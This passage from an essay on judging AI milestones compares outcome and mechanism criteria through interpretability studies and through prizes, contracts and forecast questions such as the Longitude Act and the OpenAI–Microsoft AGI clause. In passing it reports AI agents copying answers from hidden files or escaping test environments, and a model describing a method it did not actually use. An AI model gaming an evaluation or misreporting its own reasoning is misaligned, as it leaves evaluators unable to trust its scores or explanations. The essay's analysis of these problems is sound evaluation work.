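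Many individual neurons in those parts followed simple, partial rules. One responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. No single rule gives the answer, but many of them each make the right number slightly more likely. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it covered, which had been about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points. They concluded that the models used neither a general algorithm nor a memorized table of answers.

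### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a network could learn next, which avoided the difficulty of reading its internals. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It then predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

Next they trained the network a little further, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

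F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that had already worked out Newton's law should have learned this easily, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then looked for the formulas that best described its predictions for five different samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three of them didn't include distance at all.

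A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and speeds did recover Newton's law. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the original network would have had trouble inferring a small planet's mass, which hardly affects the planet's orbit. But the network could have worked out the distance from the positions it predicted so well.

The network had reached the milestone of predicting orbits, but not that of discovering the law of gravity. The researchers showed this without looking inside the network, by giving it a new task for which Newton's law would have been useful.

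### Scoring a model by its mechanism

Habibi and colleagues turned interpretability into a test with a pass rate. They gave each of their two database models 100 pairs of prompts that differed by one word in the schema. A model passed on a pair if changing the word altered its preference between answers, restoring the original activity at a single layer undid at least 90% of that effect, and the same layer also worked for many of the other pairs.

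The model trained with schemas passed 76% of the time, compared with 59% for the model trained without any. A single pass therefore raises the odds that a model learned to use schemas by a factor of only 76/59, or about 1.3.

Scores for whole queries, an ordinary outcome measure, separate the models at least as well as the test from Habibi and colleagues does. The whole-query scores differ by 22 points and the test's pass rates by 17. Habibi and colleagues argue that their test separates the models better than accuracy does, but they base this on the scores for table and column names, which differ by only about five points.

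Comparing two models also made the test more informative. Someone who tested only the second model and got 59% would have had no obvious way to tell whether that was good. The paper acknowledges that the thresholds need to be calibrated on tasks where researchers already know which mechanism a model uses.

### Is a mechanism label too uncertain to use?

Critics can object that "this model uses a genuine algorithm" is an inference from limited evidence. Nikankin and colleagues concede that they sorted neurons into categories devised by people, which may not be the ones the model uses. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a rival account of the same skill. It reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them by a method that resembles turning the hands of a clock. Experiments that changed the models' internal activity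 support both accounts. A model might therefore pass a rule requiring "a real algorithm for addition" under one account and fail it under the other.

This is a good reason not to base a milestone on such a label yet, but not to reject all evidence about the route. A test score also supports only an inference about ability, and both kinds of evidence should be judged by how often the inference is wrong. METR could state its classifier's error rates because it knew which runs had used a clue. Interpretability researchers rarely know the right answer in advance, so their error rates are much harder to measure.

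The two accounts of arithmetic disagree about which method the models use, but neither describes the models as simply recalling stored sums. An examiner who only wanted to rule that out wouldn't need to choose between them.

### Is there a right mechanism to require?

Another objection is that nobody has a full account of human reasoning, so examiners have nothing to compare a machine with. Anthropic notes that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how brains work. Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59 may look odd, but many people also estimate a sum and work out its last digit separately.

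The objection defeats any rule that an AI system must reason "as people do". It is weaker when the task determines what information a good method must use. You don't need a theory of the human mind to know that a reliable database program must look up the column names, or that the force between two bodies depends on the distance between them.

Habibi and colleagues recommend their approach only for tasks with a clear intended algorithm, not for open-ended work where several methods may be equally good. Research is largely open-ended in this way, so examiners are least able to certify the mechanism for some of the broadest milestones, such as an automated researcher.

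### Excluding bad routes

Supporters of mechanism criteria can answer both objections by disqualifying known bad routes instead of requiring proof of a good one. An examiner may not know what good reasoning looks like inside a neural network, but does know that copying the answer from a hidden file doesn't qualify. Block's argument similarly excluded the lookup machine but left room for Martians with unfamiliar minds. An examiner can prove from one clear log that an agent copied an answer, but certifying that it used a good method would require ruling out every bad one, including those nobody has thought of.

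Ruling out a bad route is still harder than detecting one, because a search that finds nothing may have missed something. *EvalSafetyGap* says that contamination detectors can find past contamination but can't certify that a model will be free of it in future.

Closing a bad route before the test is usually better than looking for signs of it afterwards. If the questions are new and have stayed private, evaluators don't have to search the model for traces of them. They can then use the log to check whether the agent got out of the test environment, which is easier.

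The rule also needs careful wording. In the Dallas example, a ban on shortcuts would disqualify Haiku's answer even though the model also took the two proper steps. A better test would check whether the model can still answer when the shortcut is unavailable. The examiner could invent a country, state in one sentence which province a town is in and in another which city is that province's capital, and then ask for the capital of the town's province. Because the places are invented, the model can't have learned a direct link between them.

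## How have prizes, contracts and forecasts decided whether a milestone was met?

Anyone who offers a prize, signs a contract or makes a bet on a milestone has to write the rule for what counts before knowing how somebody will reach the milestone. When a lot of money depends on the rule, any gap in it is likely to cause a dispute.

### The Longitude Act

In 1714 the British Parliament offered a reward for a way to find a ship's longitude, its position east or west. The Act, as transcribed by Royal Museums Greenwich, offered £10,000 for a method that "Determines the said Longitude to One Degree of a great Circle", £15,000 for two thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. The test, quoted by the blog Adam Smith, Esq. (2013), was a voyage "from Great Britain to any such Port in the West Indies" with the error staying within those limits.

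The Longitude Act set mostly an outcome criterion, since an inventor could use clocks, stars or anything else. But the method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea". The Act didn't define those words and left the decision to a group of commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude.

The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator with a clock set to London time can find a ship's longitude by comparing it with local time, found from the sun. To win the full £20,000, a clock had to be within two minutes of London time at the end of the voyage.

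John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, built a large watch that seemed to do this easily. His son William took it to Jamaica in 1761–62. After 81 days it was about five seconds off, which meant an error of roughly one nautical mile in the ship's position, well within the limit of 30.

The Board suspected luck and refused to pay the full reward. It had two good reasons for caution. Nobody knew Jamaica's longitude very precisely, so the watch's five-second error was itself uncertain. The Harrisons had also corrected for the watch's steady loss of about 2⅔ seconds a day, a rate they had not agreed with the Board before the voyage. Over 81 days the correction came to about three and a half minutes, more than the maximum error allowed.

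The smaller the error, the less plausible luck is as an explanation. Suppose a poor watch's errors on such a voyage follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five minutes. It would get within the two-minute limit 31% of the time, but within five seconds only 1.3%. On a second voyage, to Barbados in 1764, Harrison's watch was about 39 seconds out. The poor watch would do that well about 10% of the time, so its chance of matching both results would be about 1 in 700. The Board had sent astronomers to Barbados to establish the island's longitude separately.

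Parliament then changed the terms. Under an Act of 1765, Harrison would get half of the £20,000 for fully explaining how the watch worked, and the rest once further watches of the same design had been shown to work. He took the watch apart in front of experts, and the watchmaker Larcum Kendall spent more than two years building a copy. James Cook took the copy on his second voyage, in 1772, and came to rely on it.

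The Board and Parliament thus added evidence about the mechanism to a prize based on outcome. Harrison's explanation let other watchmakers judge whether there was a good reason for the watch to keep time at sea. Kendall's copy showed that success didn't depend on Harrison making the watch himself or on one exceptionally good watch.

The demand for copies was reasonable in itself, because a navy needs many watches and a design that only one man can build is hardly "practicable". But Harrison had met the numerical limits twice before he learned of the new conditions. Nevil Maskelyne, one of his judges, had also championed a rival method based on the moon. Harrison appealed to the king, and Parliament gave him another £8,750 in 1773. He received about £23,000 over his lifetime but never formally won the prize. The 1714 Act might have prevented much of the quarrel by requiring copies from the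 start.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover AGI if OpenAI achieved it. Their contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

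Most of this definition concerns results, but "highly autonomous" is a mechanism criterion because it excludes work that people have to steer. The definition doesn't list jobs or set a pass mark. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could trigger the clause, according to TechRadar. OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and would have made it itself, much as it later graded its own research intern.

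OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted a more concrete test in 2023. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

This is a bad test of general intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion by selling advertisements alongside a mediocre chatbot, while a system that could do every job in the economy might earn little if rivals sold the same thing cheaply. The test makes more sense as a way to protect investors, who wanted their returns before Microsoft's rights lapsed. The companies could still have disagreed about whether it had been met, because a system may be *able* to generate the profits years before it earns them.

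In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that any declaration of AGI by OpenAI would be "verified by an independent expert panel". OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

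An independent panel keeps an interested party from judging the milestone, but it doesn't clarify the definition. A few months later, Chen and his co-authors argued in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence. Other academics looked at much the same evidence and disagreed, so the panel's verdict might have depended mainly on who picked its members.

The panel never had to decide, because the companies replaced the trigger with dates on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive. Willison and Field (*Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*) both conclude that the AGI clause is dead.

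The terms changed shortly before OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He said this in September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have had to ask whether a formal declaration was coming and whether its payments were about to end.

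Dates are much easier to enforce than a definition of AGI. But Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 however capable OpenAI's models become, so the contract no longer serves the original aim of keeping AGI out of a commercial licence.

### Metaculus and the single-system rule

Forecasters have also needed a definition of general AI that someone can check. In January 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its terms require one system to do four things:

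- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The single-system rule is a mechanism criterion. The terms of a harder Metaculus question on general AI, as copied on the prediction site Manifold, exclude a system that is "simply … cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" for tasks like those on the list. The exclusion makes sense because the tasks are a small sample of what a general system should be able to do. Passing them all suggests wider ability only if one system does it, rather than a separate specialised program for each task.

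In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Because these are three different models, his tally doesn't show that any one system had met even three of the conditions. Crediting GPT-3 also seems generous, since it scored 88.3% on the original Winograd questions and Metaculus requires 90%.

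Still, the tally is fair evidence that a newer model could pass all three language tests, since later models in the same line can usually do what earlier ones could. The Atari game is a more serious gap. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave both the game and the single-system rule as reasons to bet against it. When that market opened, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. By Mollick's count, the conditions were still unmet four months after that date.

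AGI Society applies similar reasoning to GPT-6 Astra. Astra helped formalize and verify OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but the proof doesn't count as something Astra has done because it came from a more capable internal model.

Metaculus' way of recognising a single system is less convincing. The terms suggest that such a system could explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress during a task. But a fluent explanation doesn't show that the part of the system giving it also produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition when it had used a different one, and a language model attached to a separate game-playing program could provide good commentary by reading the program's log.

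In ARC Prize's maze game, Astra wrote separate programs for finding paths and predicting guards while it was playing. That seems quite different from engineers assembling sub-systems in advance for a known test, but the 2020 terms don't clearly distinguish the two.

Another condition on the route, that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, has become less practical. Training data drawn from a large part of the web very probably includes more than that, and outsiders usually can't check. Anyone who credits GPT-4 with the SAT milestone is either ignoring this condition or assuming that GPT-4 met it. Requiring a newly written exam would have avoided the problem.

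The harder question can be resolved by a demonstration, by a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system meets the criteria, or by a majority vote of a special committee. Brockman's remark wouldn't be enough, because he didn't say that Astra met the listed criteria. But accepting developers' statements lets a company with an interest in the answer settle the question. Such a question could also stay open only because nobody has tested the latest model on an old game under the required conditions.

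A question about one test is easier to resolve. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) asked about Chollet's original set of grid puzzles. It resolved on 20 December 2024, the day ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% using an enormous amount of computing. The foundation's grand prize also required 85%, but o3 didn't win it. The contest used a different hidden set, limited the computing and required winners to publish their code. Both decisions were right under their rules. The forecasters wanted to know whether any AI could reach the score, while the foundation wanted an efficient method that others could use.

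### Scott Alexander's image bet

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon master compositionality, the ability to put the parts of a scene together correctly. Vitor thought this would need a real model of the world. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. The best model available on 1 June 2025 would draw ten images for each of five prompts, such as a child riding a llama "with a bell on its tail through a desert". Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

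Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using images from Google's Imagen. He counted the llama, a cat in a top hat and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball as successes. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, which the bet's terms did not provide for. He argued that the farmer image should be judged leniently because the substitution had made that prompt harder.

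Many of Alexander's readers disagreed, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge the images. The cat was the only image they clearly accepted. They split five to five over whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none of them thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander agreed to wait. The bet had no condition on the route, but the parties could still dispute the result because people disagreed about whether an image was "correct in every particular".

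By June 2025, ChatGPT 4o had got all five prompts right on the first try, which left much less to dispute. Gwern accepted a slightly off-colour basketball as red and agreed that Alexander had won.

The original rule would have accepted a much worse model. Suppose a model gets any given image right only 10% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and its chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts is about 77%. The number of tries mattered in Alexander's own 2022 tests, where Google's Parti model succeeded on two prompts and got a third right in its eleventh image, one past the limit of ten.

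The psychologist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that image generators had mastered compositionality. He points out in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a company could have trained on similar pictures. He quickly found prompts on which 4o failed, including one for a bear with three heads and a bicycle with no wheels.

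Marcus is right that five published prompts are weak evidence for a general ability. But his examples don't show that 4o had memorized those prompts, because three-headed bears and wheelless bicycles are probably harder to draw than a cat in a hat. He also reports that 4o correctly drew a new scene with a scientist, a blue frisbee and a red basketball, which suggests that it had learned more than the five prompts. A fairer check would use new prompts of the same difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did with school arithmetic. Alexander found that 4o still failed on a longer prompt of his own.

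### The rules compared

| Rule | Who judges | Is the route mentioned? | Must the result be repeated? | What happens in an unforeseen case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude Act, 1714 | Commissioners | Only as "practicable and useful" | No, one voyage is enough | Commissioners decide |
| Longitude terms, 1765 | Commissioners | Yes, the inventor must explain the watch | Yes, with further watches | Commissioners decide; Harrison turned to Parliament |
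| OpenAI and Microsoft, October 2025 | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | Not in the reported profit test | No public requirement | No public rule; the companies renegotiated |
| Metaculus, harder question | Anyone who sees a demonstration, the developers, or a committee | Yes, one system must do everything | Not in general | A committee can vote |
| Alexander's bet | The two bettors, then Gwern | No | No, one good image in ten is enough | The bettors agree, or Gwern decides |

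The Longitude Board and Alexander's critics both worried that a result might be luck, and the natural remedy was to repeat the test. This was expensive for Harrison, who needed another ocean voyage, but it costs very little with an image generator. If Alexander's bet had required eight good images out of ten, the model with a 10% success rate would have had almost no chance of passing.

Repetition doesn't help when people disagree about what counts as a success, so the choice of judge still matters. Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* is based on a bet between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and resolves to yes if either of them acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. The winner's opinion is therefore enough, although an admission from the loser would be better evidence.
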